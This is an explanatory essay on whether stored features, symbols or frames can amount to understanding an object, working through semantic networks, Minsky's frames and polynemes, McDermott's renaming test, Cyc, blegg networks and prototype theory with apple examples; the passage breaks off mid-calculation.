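# Can a set of features amount to understanding an object?

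## What are symbols, features and understanding?

Whether a set of features can amount to understanding an object is a question in the philosophy of mind and in knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs can store and use knowledge. If a system stored thousands of facts about apples, each as an attribute with a value (colour red, shape round, taste sweet), would it understand apples? Some researchers think it could, provided the facts were rich enough and connected in the right way. Others think that more facts of this kind would only give the system more symbols to manipulate. They disagree partly about machines and partly about what "understand" means. People who understand apples can usually reason about them, have thoughts that are about them, and know what it is like to bite into one. In a machine, these abilities may not have to occur together.

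### An apple in three forms

A semantic network stores knowledge as a graph, with named links between named nodes. The apple is one node, APPLE, and everything the program has on apples lies in the links:

```
IS-A(APPLE, FRUIT)
GROWS-ON(APPLE, APPLE-TREE)
HAS-PART(APPLE, STEM)
HAS-PART(FRUIT, SEEDS)
```

APPLE is a symbol, a token that the system handles by its form alone. Each full line is a symbol structure, an expression that joins several symbols according to a rule. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) describes symbols as physical patterns that can occur as parts of such expressions, and allows a symbol to designate any expression.

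The network lets a program chain facts together. Suppose the programmer adds a rule: if x IS-A y, and y HAS-PART z, then x HAS-PART z. The program matches x to APPLE, y to FRUIT and z to SEEDS, and adds a line the programmer didn't enter, HAS-PART(APPLE, SEEDS). The same rule works for pears and plums, so the program can answer many more questions than a small network has lines. But the program also wrongly concludes that seedless grapes have seeds, because the rule doesn't allow exceptions.

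Frames handle exceptions better. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, complained that the units in most theories of thought were too small and too unstructured, and he proposed a bigger one. A frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the particulars. A frame for an apple might look like this:

| Slot | Default value | Condition on the value |
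|---|---|---|
| kind | fruit | must point to another frame |
| colour | red | red, green, yellow or a mixture |
| shape | round | must be a shape |
| diameter | 7 cm | between 3 and 12 cm |
| taste | sweet | must be a taste |
| grows on | apple tree | must point to the frame of a plant |

The slot and its default form an attribute-value pair, which is a property dimension and its setting for one object. The whole frame, with its links and conditions, is a feature structure. "Feature" is the broadest of these terms and covers any property that a system represents an object as having, whether all-or-nothing or a matter of degree.

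If someone tells the program only that there is an apple in the bag, the program can assume by default that the apple is red and about 7 cm across. Minsky attached such defaults loosely so that better information could replace them. If the program is then told that the apple is a Granny Smith, it changes red to green and keeps the rest. A round object 30 cm across fails the apple frame's condition on diameter, and Minsky wanted such failures to guide the choice of another frame, perhaps the one for a pumpkin.

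Frames can also share slots. Minsky's example is a cube with different decorations on its faces. When the viewer moves to the right, face A drops out of sight, face B shifts to the left and a new face C appears. Minsky's program switches to a second frame, puts B in its left-face slot and keeps A in a slot marked invisible, so a step back to the left restores the first view with no new visual analysis. A program that analysed each view afresh would lose A and have to work out B again. Shared slots would also keep track of a bruise on the far side of an apple. Minsky admitted that he wrote as though it were obvious how conditions and values attach to slots, when it is not. *Frame-Based Systems*, an encyclopedia entry by Bernhard Nebel, recounts how later researchers developed description logics, which capture the declarative part of frames in a language with a logical semantics.

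A vector of graded features represents the apple as a list of numbers. Here are four invented features, on a scale from 0 to 1, for an apple and two other things:

| | red | round | sweet | crisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| pear | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| cricket ball | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A program can now measure how alike two things are. The usual recipe, which Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, described, is to treat each object as a point in space and sum the squares of the differences. For the apple and the pear this gives

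√(0.6² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.4²) = √0.69 ≈ 0.83,

and for the apple and the cricket ball √1.18 ≈ 1.09, so the pear is the apple's nearer neighbour. Take away sweetness and crispness, however, and the cricket ball is much nearer, at 0.22 against 0.72 for the pear. Minsky stressed this dependence on the choice of representation, and added that the right measure also depends on the goal. Two armchairs of the same shape are alike for sitting in and may be quite unlike for someone who has to carry them upstairs.

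The numbers for an object's features can come from people. The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain's *Property Norms* covers 638 concrete concepts, with 30 participants for each, and records how often participants produced each property. It merges different wordings, so "tastes good", "is delicious" and "is yummy" all count towards the feature *is tasty* for apple. These counts measure how readily people mention a property, which is not quite the same as how strongly the object has it. For example, few people would think to write that an apple is smaller than a house, although it is true.

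Numbers can also come from text. Kennington (2026) describes a simple method in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It takes, say, the thousand most common words in a large collection of writing and counts how often each appears within five words of the word of interest. In a small example borrowed from a textbook, "apricot" and "pineapple" have identical rows of counts because both appear near "boil", "large", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" appear near "data" and "function". Strictly, these counts describe the word "apricot" and not the fruit, though the two are plainly related.

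Each column in all these tables has a label that a person can read, but a distributed representation need not have such labels. It represents the apple as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which also helps represent other things, so there may be no single part of the system that stands for "red". *19.5 Polynemes*, a section of Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, describes one intermediate design, in which the word "apple" sets the states of separate agencies for colour, shape and size.

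### Syntax, semantics, reference and grounding

Syntax is the form of the symbols and the rules for handling them. The rule about seeds is syntactic because it applies to APPLE based on APPLE's position next to IS-A. Semantics is what the symbols mean. For example, APPLE stands for apples, and IS-A(APPLE, FRUIT) is true because apples are fruit.

Logicians state this exactly using model-theoretic semantics, which Baggio (2025) describes in *Meaning*. A function maps each expression to a set of things. "Red" maps to the set of red things, "apple" to the set of apples, and "red apple" to the set of things in both. The sets and the function make up a model, and whether a sentence is true depends on which sets are chosen. In Baggio's example, "Engines emit CO2" is true in a model where "engines" refers to fossil fuel motors and false in one where it refers to electric motors. The theory shows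 how the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words, but the theorist supplies the link between each word and its set.

Reference is the relation between a word or a mental state and the thing it is about, its referent. Gottlob Frege called the way a word presents that thing its sense. Kennington illustrates the difference with Frege's own example: "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. A list of features seems more like a sense than a referent. For example, Baggio mentions theories that define "boy" as young + male + human. Such a definition describes boys, but it is not itself a boy and does not refer to any particular one.

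Newell and Simon defined a related notion, designation, by what a system can do. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Suppose a robot holds a record for one apple on a table. If the record guides the robot's arm to that apple, it designates the apple. The definition also applies inside the machine, since a symbol that gives access to another stored expression designates that expression. A program with no camera and no arm could therefore hold many symbols that designate other expressions but none that designates an apple.

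Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or features to the things they are about without an outside interpreter. Logic alone does not provide it. In logical notation "there is a red apple" becomes

∃x (red(x) ∧ apple(x)),

which reads: there is some x such that x is red and x is an apple. Here "red" acts as a function that must return true or false for any x, and, as Kennington points out with the example of a big grey elephant, the notation contains no way of telling which. For people he looks to experience. They know what chairs are from seeing them, fitting their bodies into them and feeling the relief of sitting down after a long time standing. On this account "red" connects to vision, "smoky" to smell and "sharp" to touch, and an apple would draw on several senses at once. Kennington allows that a person could grasp something of "red" without any of this, for instance that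 it is a colour and that apples and vehicles can have it.

### Competence, aboutness and experience

If a woman has read everything ever written about the mangosteen, a tropical fruit with a purple rind and white flesh, but has never encountered one, does she understand mangosteens?

She certainly has a good deal of competence, which means handling the object well in inference and action. She can say where the trees grow, what the fruit costs and which recipes would ruin it, but she may be less consistent in action. In *Truly Part Of You* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that someone who has only heard facts about beavers may fail to recognise one, while someone who has watched a beaver chew a log will recognise the animal whatever it is called. The reader of mangosteen books would probably do better than that at a market stall, since good books describe the rind, but she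 might struggle to judge ripeness with her thumb.

Her beliefs also seem to have aboutness, meaning they refer to mangosteens rather than to some other fruit or to nothing. This does not appear to require full knowledge. Baggio cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of the word "water", which refers to H2O even when speakers know no chemistry. But there may be a limit. Yudkowsky reports the philosopher Donald Davidson's remark that someone who thinks beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers, not even false ones. The two verdicts are compatible, and the mangosteen reader is in a better position than either Putnam's speaker, who is missing a fact, or Davidson's believer, who has nearly everything wrong.

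She lacks experience of the fruit, in the sense of consciously grasping it. In the blog post *Doing and Feeling*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad says that a conscious state is one that it feels like something to be in. Tasting a mangosteen feels like something, and she has never been in that state. People will differ on whether this leaves a gap in her understanding of the fruit or only in her enjoyment of it.

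It is also possible to have some of the three without the others. A toddler who loves apples has experience of them, and presumably has thoughts about them, but can infer very little. A sorting machine in a packing plant may grade apples by size and colour faster than any person, which is a narrow competence, but few people would say it tastes anything. It is much harder to say whether its internal states are *about* apples.

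A computer with thousands of stored facts resembles the mangosteen reader in some respects, but she has the advantage of having eaten other fruit. When she reads that the flesh is sweet and white, she already knows sweetness and whiteness from other things, and only the combination is new. The computer may have no such experience to draw on. Its words, like those she reads, come from writers who had encountered the fruit, but how much that contributes to its understanding is an open question. Baggio describes the internal states of current AI systems as largely parasitic on human meaning and leaves open whether future systems could have meaning of their own.

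### The main positions

One position is that meaning arises from symbol structure. Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, a machine that builds and transforms such structures, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Another position is that symbols alone are not enough and that meaning needs rich features working in parallel. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) develops this view by building concepts from patterns that interact with layers of sensory feature detectors. The philosopher John Searle, known for the Chinese room thought experiment, rejects both positions and holds that manipulating structure never yields understanding, however much structure there is. These positions do not all concern the same sense of understanding. Newell and Simon defined intelligent action by behaviour that suits the system's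 ends and adapts to its surroundings, which is a matter of competence, so a machine could bear out their hypothesis without refuting Searle.

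## Does a named symbol carry any meaning?

Working programs supported the view that meaning arises from symbol structure. Quillian's *Semantic Memory* (1966) described one of the earliest, a computer model of how a person might store the meanings of words, which drew its facts from an ordinary dictionary. Some earlier question-answering programs stored text word for word, so they could retrieve a relevant statement but seldom infer anything from it. Others arranged their facts in a single hierarchy, which became too rigid as the material grew. Quillian used a network in which any word could be the starting point.

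In Quillian's semantic network, each sense of a word has exactly one "type" node, which heads that sense's definition. "Plant" has three, for the living thing, for industrial apparatus, and for putting something into the earth. The words inside a definition appear as "token" nodes, and every token points to the type node of its own word. A program can therefore start at a word, read its definition, jump to the definition of each word in it, and so on. Quillian called all the nodes it could reach this way, together with the relations among them, the word's full concept. He allowed no primitive concepts. His network was already a kind of feature structure, because he thought of the nodes more as properties than as words, gave them optional tags for degree in nine steps, and described an encoded definition as a bundle of attribute values.

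To compare two words, the program searches outwards from each in turn. It tags each new node with the starting word and the previous node. When it reaches a node already tagged from the other word, it has found something the two words share, and it can follow the tags back to both. The searches from "cry" and "comfort" meet at SAD, and the program prints that to cry is, among other things, to make a sad sound, and that to comfort can be to make something less sad. For "plant" and "live", it prints that a plant gets food from the air, and that a being has to take in this food to keep alive. The first half comes from the definition of "plant" and the second from the definition of "food". Nobody had entered the combination, and Quillian counted it as an inference.

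The tests were small. He encoded 50 or 60 definitions and loaded at most twenty at a time. His hopes rested on how fast the routes multiply: if each node leads to three others, the number of routes up to ten steps long is

3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,572.

He estimated that 850 definitions would let the program produce more than three and a half million short passages.

However, a human coder did much of the work. The coder read each dictionary entry, decided which sense of each word it used, and drew the links, relying on everyday knowledge that the dictionary left out. The network therefore recorded what a person had understood. Quillian had spent two years trying to get the computer to do this reading and concluded that the task was much too difficult.

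Newell and Simon made the general claim in their physical symbol system hypothesis, which says that such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that any system with general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" meant that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical law, like the doctrine that living things consist of cells, and accepted that it could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was a growing list of programs. Chess programs, for instance, had gone from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs within ten or fifteen years. For necessity they pointed to psychology, where programs modelled what people said while thinking aloud over a problem, and to the lack of any rival theory specific enough to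 compete. That last argument has weakened the most, since neural networks now do many of the same tasks without symbols of this kind.

Newell and Simon recalled that logicians had made progress by treating logic as a game with meaningless tokens, and that the early theory of computation worked with bare strings of zeroes and ones. List processing, which came in 1956, let one list hold the address of another. Colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data, and found it strange that the symbols only designated further symbol structures. Newell and Simon considered an address a physical model of designation. It is also a good example of a name that means nothing by itself, because a programmer can move a list and update every pointer to it, and the program will run as before.

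### The renaming test

Programmers rarely write addresses, though. They write words like APPLE and HAPPINESS, which the AI researcher Drew McDermott thought were misleading them. His *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) attacked what he called wishful mnemonics. Paine (2009), in a review of the same title, explains that these are names for what a programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. An obvious example is a procedure named UNDERSTAND. McDermott also criticized the name of Newell and Simon's own General Problem Solver and proposed the more modest "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

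His remedy was to take the names away. LISP, the language in which many AI researchers worked, can generate a fresh, meaningless name on request, known as a gensym. Here is the test on a single fact, one name at a time:

```
IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)
IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)
IS-A(G1072, G1073)
G1071(G1072, G1073)
```

The first line reads like a claim about psychology because a reader knows that happiness is pleasant, that it passes, and that people have it and stones don't. The program contains none of this knowledge. In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky describes the HAPPINESS node as "a naked LISP token with a suggestive English name". McDermott replaced only STATE-OF-MIND, which gives the second line, and found that it already "looks much more dubious". Yudkowsky goes on to the last line, from which nobody could tell whether the program was about hamburgers, apples or happiness. He says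 the English names "don't grow back" if they are deleted.

The renaming does nothing to the program's reasoning, provided the programmer replaces each name everywhere it occurs, including in the rules. Take the rule about seeds from the apple network, with G1 for IS-A and G4 for HAS-PART:

```
G1(G2, G3)
G4(G3, G5)
if G1(x, y) and G4(y, z), then G4(x, z)
```

The program still adds G4(G2, G5), which used to read HAS-PART(APPLE, SEEDS), and it takes the same steps in the same order. So whatever the reader lost when the names changed was never part of the inference.

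Names do matter when a program communicates with people in words. Quillian's program builds its English from the names of the nodes, so if they were all replaced with arbitrary codes, it would print sentences such as "G31 is, among other things, to G8 a G40 G12." A separate table pairing each node with an English word would fix this without changing the nodes.

McDermott's second complaint concerned what a fact does once it is in the program. The whole problem, he wrote, was getting the hearer to "notice" what it had been told, which is much less than understanding it. If a program has no rule that uses its one link about happiness, adding that link does little more than let the program repeat it. The link from APPLE to FRUIT does more, because a rule uses it to derive a new line about seeds. People can also hold a fact without using it. Yudkowsky imagines someone who hears from a physicist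 that light is waves and believes it. If the listener would have expected the same things to happen after hearing that light is made of little curvy things, then IS-A(LIGHT, WAVES) does no more in the listener's head than in a program with no rule that uses it.

### Stored sums and deleted facts

In the longer work from 2002, Yudkowsky calls semantic networks "poisonous to AI research". His reason is that they copy the surface of thought and leave out the processes underneath, and he illustrates it with addition. A computer chip adds two numbers by combining two rows of 32 bits according to a few rules. Now imagine researchers who know nothing about those rules and try to build an expert on arithmetic by storing every sum as a separate fact: two and two make four, twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. There are 2³² possible values for each number, so the full table needs

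2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

entries, or about eighteen billion billion.

Yudkowsky gives this imaginary field the same problems as artificial intelligence. Volunteers join internet projects to encode all the knowledge that addition requires. Some philosophers say the token *thirty-seven* has meaning because it refers to thirty-seven objects in the world, while others say it gets its meaning from its relations to other tokens. Optimists blame slow computers for the failure of Artificial Addition, and nobody suspects that a short procedure would make the table unnecessary.

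He then admits that the analogy is partly unfair. Even if his imaginary researchers would run into these troubles, that does not prove that the real field's troubles have the same cause. The table of sums is also better than a semantic network in that its regularities are real, and he thinks even a Martian reading the code could work out that it was about addition.

The Martian could identify the numbers even if each one in the table had a random name. One token leaves every other token unchanged when added to it, so it must be 0. Of the rest, only one is never the sum of two nonzero tokens, so it must be 1. Adding 1 to itself gives 2, and the remaining numbers follow. Yudkowsky says that in a semantic network, by contrast, there would be no way to tell whether G0025 had meant *hamburger* or *chair*. He doesn't prove this, and it may depend on how many relations the network holds. The structure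 of the stored sums identifies their subject matter, but the sums still fail as a way of *doing* arithmetic. A system can therefore represent a subject recognisably and still lack the process that makes someone competent at it.

*Truly Part Of You* turns the arithmetic example into a test that people can apply to themselves: if someone deleted this piece of knowledge, could I regenerate it? A program that only stores Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen cannot, so a human would have to type the line in again. A program that adds can work out the answer. The test is stricter when more is deleted. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost only the proofs, but is less sure that he would rediscover the theorem if he lost that too. He also describes a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. An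 apprentice who has learned only the routine won't know what to do after dropping in one pebble too many.

Semantic networks do better on this test than the stored sums might suggest. If someone deletes HAS-PART(APPLE, SEEDS) from the apple network, the rule about parts restores it. Quillian wanted his program's memory to store only facts the program could not otherwise generate or infer, which is close to the ideal behind this test. But if someone deletes IS-A(APPLE, FRUIT), nothing in the network will restore it, whereas a person who had forgotten that apples are fruit could work it out again by cutting one open and finding the seeds.

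The regeneration test also has a limit when applied to people. A commenter on *Truly Part Of You* points out that nobody can derive the word for "desk" in a foreign language from anything except the word itself. Someone who forgets it has to look it up, just as the program has to wait for its human, yet that person may have understood the word well the day before. The test is a good measure of whether knowledge has a source inside the system, but a poorer one of whether a symbol refers to anything.

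### Cyc

If the only trouble with small networks is their size, adding more facts should fix it. Cyc was the largest attempt to do this by hand. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give a computer the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. By 2017 it held about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules and assertions, most of them written by people.

A store of that size soon runs into contradictions. Cyc's designers divided it into "microtheories", each of which only has to be internally consistent. In an example from Stanford Magazine, "Vampires don't exist" belongs to one microtheory and "Dracula is a vampire" to another. The same article reports uses Lenat had in mind, such as web searches that match content instead of key words, or a word processor that could detect that a writer had promised three topics and delivered two. Software can now do these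 things, but mostly with language models that learned from text rather than from facts people entered one by one.

Cyc had some practical uses, such as helping researchers at the Cleveland Clinic query a database of patients. But Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had expected that by the mid-1990s it would know enough to learn mainly by reading, and decades later people were still writing rules for it. This failure could mean that Yudkowsky's story about addition applies to common sense, but it could also mean that common sense needs far more than 24.5 million statements, or that the software that reasoned over them was too weak. So Cyc is evidence that adding named facts by hand is a slow way to build competence, and weaker evidence about why.

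The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had objected to the plan early on, in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He accepted that intelligence takes a great deal of knowledge, but objected that they went straight from this broad idea to detailed proposals for a database, with hardly any account of how representations come to mean something. He held that meaning depends partly on the situation and on how an agent uses a representation. "The apples are ripe" might tell a farmer to start picking and a shopkeeper to sell quickly, but the stored sentence alone doesn't determine either use. Microtheories partly address the point about situations, since they let the same sentence be true in one context and false in another. They do less to address the point about use, because the database itself doesn't pick or sell apples.

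### Meaning in the axioms

Defenders of symbolic systems can accept nearly everything McDermott said about names. They reply that the axioms carry the meaning in a formal system, and that nobody thought the names did. The mathematician David Hilbert is said to have remarked that one should be able to replace "points, lines and planes" in geometry with "tables, chairs and beer mugs". The theorems would still follow, because the proofs use only the relations the axioms define between these things.

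The reply extends to semantic networks because a logician can rewrite most of them as ordinary logic. *Extending the Expressive Power of Semantic Networks* treats the two notations as close kin and often gives both versions of a statement side by side. IS-A(APPLE, FRUIT), for example, becomes

∀x (apple(x) → fruit(x)),

or "for every x, if x is an apple then x is a fruit". With random names it becomes ∀x (G2(x) → G3(x)), and it still rules something out: nothing can be a G2 without being a G3. Apples and fruit fit, and so do dogs and mammals, while apples and red things don't, because some apples are green. Each further axiom can exclude more candidates. Whether enough of them could ever leave apples as the only candidate is a harder question, but even one axiom excludes more than a bare name does.

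Some engineers take it for granted that names are irrelevant. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019) describes a system that learns procedures from spoken or written language and controls a small forklift robot. Its semantic network can record that an object is orange and that orange is a colour. In the paper's words, the names of the nodes "are irrelevant and are merely for debugging purposes". The controller's output goes through the robot's own "grounding functions", so what the robot does depends on those functions and on the links in the network, not on the nodes' names.

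The robot also shows that the renaming test is ambiguous. Yudkowsky's version measures what an outsider could work out from a printed listing of the program. That is fair to a network like Quillian's, which consists only of the listing, but less fair to a system with sensors and motors, because the listing omits some of its connections. Renaming the symbols in such a system doesn't change its access to objects, which Newell and Simon called designation. Brains pass the test in the same way, since neurons have no English labels.

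McDermott and the defenders therefore agree on more than the tone of his paper suggests. The name APPLE only makes a program easier for people to read, and a programmer who feels that a program understands apples should check whether they still feel that way once APPLE is renamed G2. The structure that remains rules out some interpretations and supports some inferences. Yudkowsky thinks the structure in a semantic network is far too little, and would build concepts out of sensory patterns instead. The renaming test can't settle whether he is right, because it doesn't change the relations among the symbols.

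## What does a rich set of features add?

Quillian's program followed one link at a time, so it used only a few facts about an object at each step. Other designs keep many features of an object active at once, so that a few can bring back the rest and one feature can change another.

### One signal, several agencies

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described the mind as many simple processes, or agents, organised into agencies that each do one kind of job. A polyneme is an agent that sends the same signal to several agencies and has a different effect on each. The book's section *Objects and Properties* uses the word "apple" as an example. Hearing it puts the colour agency into its state for red and the shape agency into a state for a dented sphere with a stem, while the agencies for taste and size react according to memories of earlier apples.

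The signal could be any pattern, so by itself it describes an apple no more than the token G2 does. *Polynemes* explains that each agency has to learn its own response to the signal, and keeps that response in a private memory close to where it will use it. Unlike G2, the signal sets several specialised systems to work at the same moment.

Minsky kept the agencies separate because he thought the most useful properties are ones that hardly interact. Painting a car doesn't change its size or shape, so a person can imagine it in another colour without rethinking the rest. Separate agencies also save a lot of storage. Four agencies with ten states each, for colour, shape, size and material, need only 40 states in total to represent 10,000 kinds of object, including many that nobody has ever seen. Someone who has never seen a blue apple can picture one by changing only the state of the colour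 agency.

### Three properties out of five

*Recognizing Thoughts*, from the same book, describes two ways to get someone to think of an apple. You can hold up an apple and ask what it is, or you can ask, with no apple in sight, what we call those round, red, thin-peeled fruits. Minsky considered these tasks much alike because there is no real apple in the brain in either case, and some part of the mind has to recognise what is happening in other parts. He therefore attached a recogniser to the apple polyneme, with inputs from the agencies rather than directly from the senses.

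In *Closing the Ring*, the recogniser checks for five properties and fires if it finds any three. Suppose the five are those in this table, where 1 means that an object has the property:

| | red | round | thin-peeled | fruit | tastes of apple | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red apple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Granny Smith | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| tomato | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| pomegranate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
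| cricket ball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Now a man with his eyes shut bites into something that tastes of apple, has a thin peel and is plainly a fruit. These three clues bring the total to 3, so the recogniser fires and activates the polyneme. The polyneme signals all the agencies, and the colour and shape agencies switch to red and round, the two properties missing from the clues.

Five yes-or-no properties can occur in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The recogniser responds to any combination that includes at least three of the five, which is 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 combinations, or half. If it required all five, it would respond to only one combination, and there would be no missing properties to fill in.

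The drawback is that the recogniser makes mistakes. As Minsky points out, a tomato or a pomegranate can also set it off, and the loop then adds the taste of an apple to the tomato's features. Raising the threshold to four excludes the pomegranate but not the tomato, while raising it to five excludes the tomato but also the Granny Smith. No threshold can separate the tomato from the Granny Smith, since both score four, although counting taste double would. Minsky accepted such errors because he thought that human memory owes much of its power to not having to be perfect.

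Filling in the missing properties also depends on how features occur together in the world. Yudkowsky's essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* describes objects as points in a space. Birds form clusters in this space, with robins, sparrows and pigeons close together near the centre and penguins and ostriches further out. If objects filled the space evenly instead, so that all 32 combinations in the apple example were equally common, knowing three properties would not help anyone predict the other two.

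This can be true even if Minsky is right to prefer properties that don't interact. A painter can change a car's colour without changing its shape, yet colour and shape can go together among the fruit in a shop. A system can use the clusters to guess what an object is like, and it can imagine how the object could be different because the properties can change independently.

### Two ways to connect five features

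Minsky's design has a separate agent for apples. Yudkowsky's *Neural Categories* (2008) compares a network that has a separate unit for the category with one that does not. In his example, a factory sorts "bleggs" from "rubes". Bleggs are blue, egg-shaped and furry, and they glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, cube-shaped and smooth, and they don't glow and contain palladium. Each of the five features has a unit, which is positive for the blegg value and negative for the rube value.

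In the first network, every unit connects to every other. The connections get their strengths from Hebb's rule, one of the earliest learning rules for neural networks: if two units are often active together, strengthen the connection between them. In the second network, each feature connects only to a central unit that stands for "blegg". With N features, the first network needs N(N − 1)/2 links and the second needs N:

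| Features | Every feature to every other | Every feature to a central unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |

An object comes down the conveyor belt that is furry and egg-shaped but reddish purple, which Yudkowsky scores as −2/3 for colour. Nobody has checked whether it glows or what is inside. Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that the other two known features score 1 and that every link has a strength of 1. The central unit in the second network adds up

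1 + 1 − 2/3 = 4/3.

This is positive, so it pushes the two unknown units towards "glows" and "contains vanadium". The whole calculation takes one step in and one step out.

In the first network, the three known features push each unknown unit by the same 4/3. But the two unknown units are also connected, so each pushes the other higher without any new observation. Yudkowsky describes this as counting the evidence twice. Such a network may also oscillate or take a long time to settle, which is a serious fault when it needs to recognize a danger quickly, such as a tiger.

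The extra links are useful. Suppose red objects never glow, but red furry ones are like bleggs in every other way. The first network can represent this with a strong negative link from colour to glow. In the second network, colour can affect glow only through the central unit, which also affects everything else. Neither network can represent some patterns. Suppose sea-blue colour and a spheroid shape are each evidence of vanadium on their own, but objects with both always contain palladium. Adding up the evidence then gives the wrong answer, and the network needs an extra unit for the combination.

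The first network also shows that a system can deal with a kind of object without a symbol for it. Its units tend to settle into the blegg pattern when enough of the pattern is present. Someone who tried the renaming test on this network could rename the labels of the five features but would find no BLEGG label.

The central unit lets the network run quickly with little computation, and it may represent the hidden cause of the features as well as the cluster. A commenter on the essay argues that features rarely go together by accident, and that one physical process probably makes bleggs while another makes rubes. An apple's seeds, peel and taste, for example, all come from the same biology.

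Yudkowsky thinks the central unit also creates an illusion. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, about 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium. Such an object belongs in the rube bin, but anyone who wants to know whether it will glow should treat it as a blegg. Checking every feature answers both practical questions. Yet in a network with a central unit, that unit's activation can still vary, and Yudkowsky suggests that this is why people still feel the need to ask whether the object is *really* a blegg. He gives the same explanation for why people who agree on Pluto's orbit, shape and mass still argue about whether it is a planet. In the first network, every unit corresponds to something a worker can test, so no such question would remain.

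This is a conjecture about human psychology, which Yudkowsky supports with examples rather than experiments. He admits that neither network is biologically realistic, though he guesses that the brain is closer to the second. A later commenter thinks the cortex is more like a sparsely connected version of the first. Another replies that people seem to use both kinds of connection. For example, someone who sees a sliver of a label may recognise a Coke can and infer the rest of the design from that, but a dented hot-pink Mercedes is surprising because we know how colours, dents and makes of car go together.

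The blegg argument works only because the worker has already checked everything there is to check. People who agree on what a program can do still dispute whether its states refer to apples and whether it experiences anything, so "does the program really understand apples?" can't be dismissed as the same kind of leftover question.

### Attributes, values and constraints

Neither network can represent how the parts of an object fit together. Minsky acknowledged the same limit in his lists of properties, which can't express, for example, that a car's wheels must be underneath its body. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed a richer format in 1992. He borrowed the name "frame" from artificial intelligence, but intended his frames to describe how people represent every sort of category, from animals to mental events.

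Evans and Green (2006), in *The Encyclopaedic View of Meaning*, work through a simplified version of Barsalou's frame for a car. A plain list of features would include a driver, an engine and wheels, but would omit that the driver has to start the engine, or that the engine turns the axles, which turn the wheels. In Barsalou's frame, the attributes include driver, transmission and fuel, and fuel can have the value petrol or diesel. A value can have subtypes, such as leaded and unleaded petrol. The frame also contains what Barsalou called structural invariants, which are relations between attributes that hold for nearly all cars, whatever the values. For example, the driver controls the engine's speed whether the driver is Sue or Mike, and whether the engine has four cylinders or eight.

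Linguists have since made the format more exact. Löbner (2014), in *Evidence for Frames from Human Language*, treats each attribute as a function that gives every object exactly one value at the most specific level of description. Colour can be an attribute of a plain red ball because the ball has one colour, but "child" can't be an attribute of a person, who may have three children. The condition also excludes IS-A, the link semantic networks relied on most, because an apple is a fruit, a food and a physical object at once.

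In a frame, a value can have attributes of its own, which helps describe objects whose parts differ. Petersen (2007), in *Representation of Concepts as Frames*, draws a frame for a lolly with a long green stick and a round red body. The list "red, green, round, long" would not record which part is red, which is a case of the binding problem. In the frame, red is the colour of the body and green the colour of the stick. The frame also gives the stick and the body the same factory as their producer, so it excludes a lolly whose body comes from a sweet factory in Belgium and whose stick comes from a paper mill in Canada. A frame for an apple would likewise need to separate the colours of its parts, because the skin may be red while the flesh is white.

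Some constraints restrict the values of a single attribute, like the condition on an apple's diameter. Löbner also mentions constraints that make the values of two attributes vary together. An example would be a rule that unripe apples of some variety are both green and sour. If a program with this rule learns that an apple is unripe, it can adjust the apple's colour and taste together. Without the rule, it could describe the apple as unripe, red and sweet, and nothing in the frame would mark this as odd.

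### What "red" does to "apple"

People understand "striped apple" the first time they hear it, so they can't have learned a separate representation for every such phrase. In *Combining Prototypes*, Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988) tried to explain how someone could build the representation of a phrase from its parts. They define a prototype as a stored description of the properties that things of some kind usually have. Each attribute in it has a weight, which reflects how well the attribute distinguishes things of that kind from others, and each value of an attribute has a number of votes, which reflect how prominent the value is.

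Here is their illustration for "apple", with two particular apples to compare with it:

| Attribute | Weight | Prototype of "apple" | A red apple | A brown apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 1 | red 25, green 5 | red 30 | brown 30 |
| shape | 0.5 | round 15, cylindrical 5 | round 20 | round 20 |
| texture | 0.25 | smooth 25, rough 5 | smooth 30 | smooth 30 |

To score an apple against the prototype, they use a rule from the psychologist Amos Tversky. For each attribute, count the votes that the two have in common, subtract the votes that only the prototype has and the votes that only the apple has, and multiply by the weight. The red apple has 25 red votes in common with the prototype. The prototype has 5 green votes that the apple lacks, and the apple has 5 extra red ones. With the other attributes, the total is

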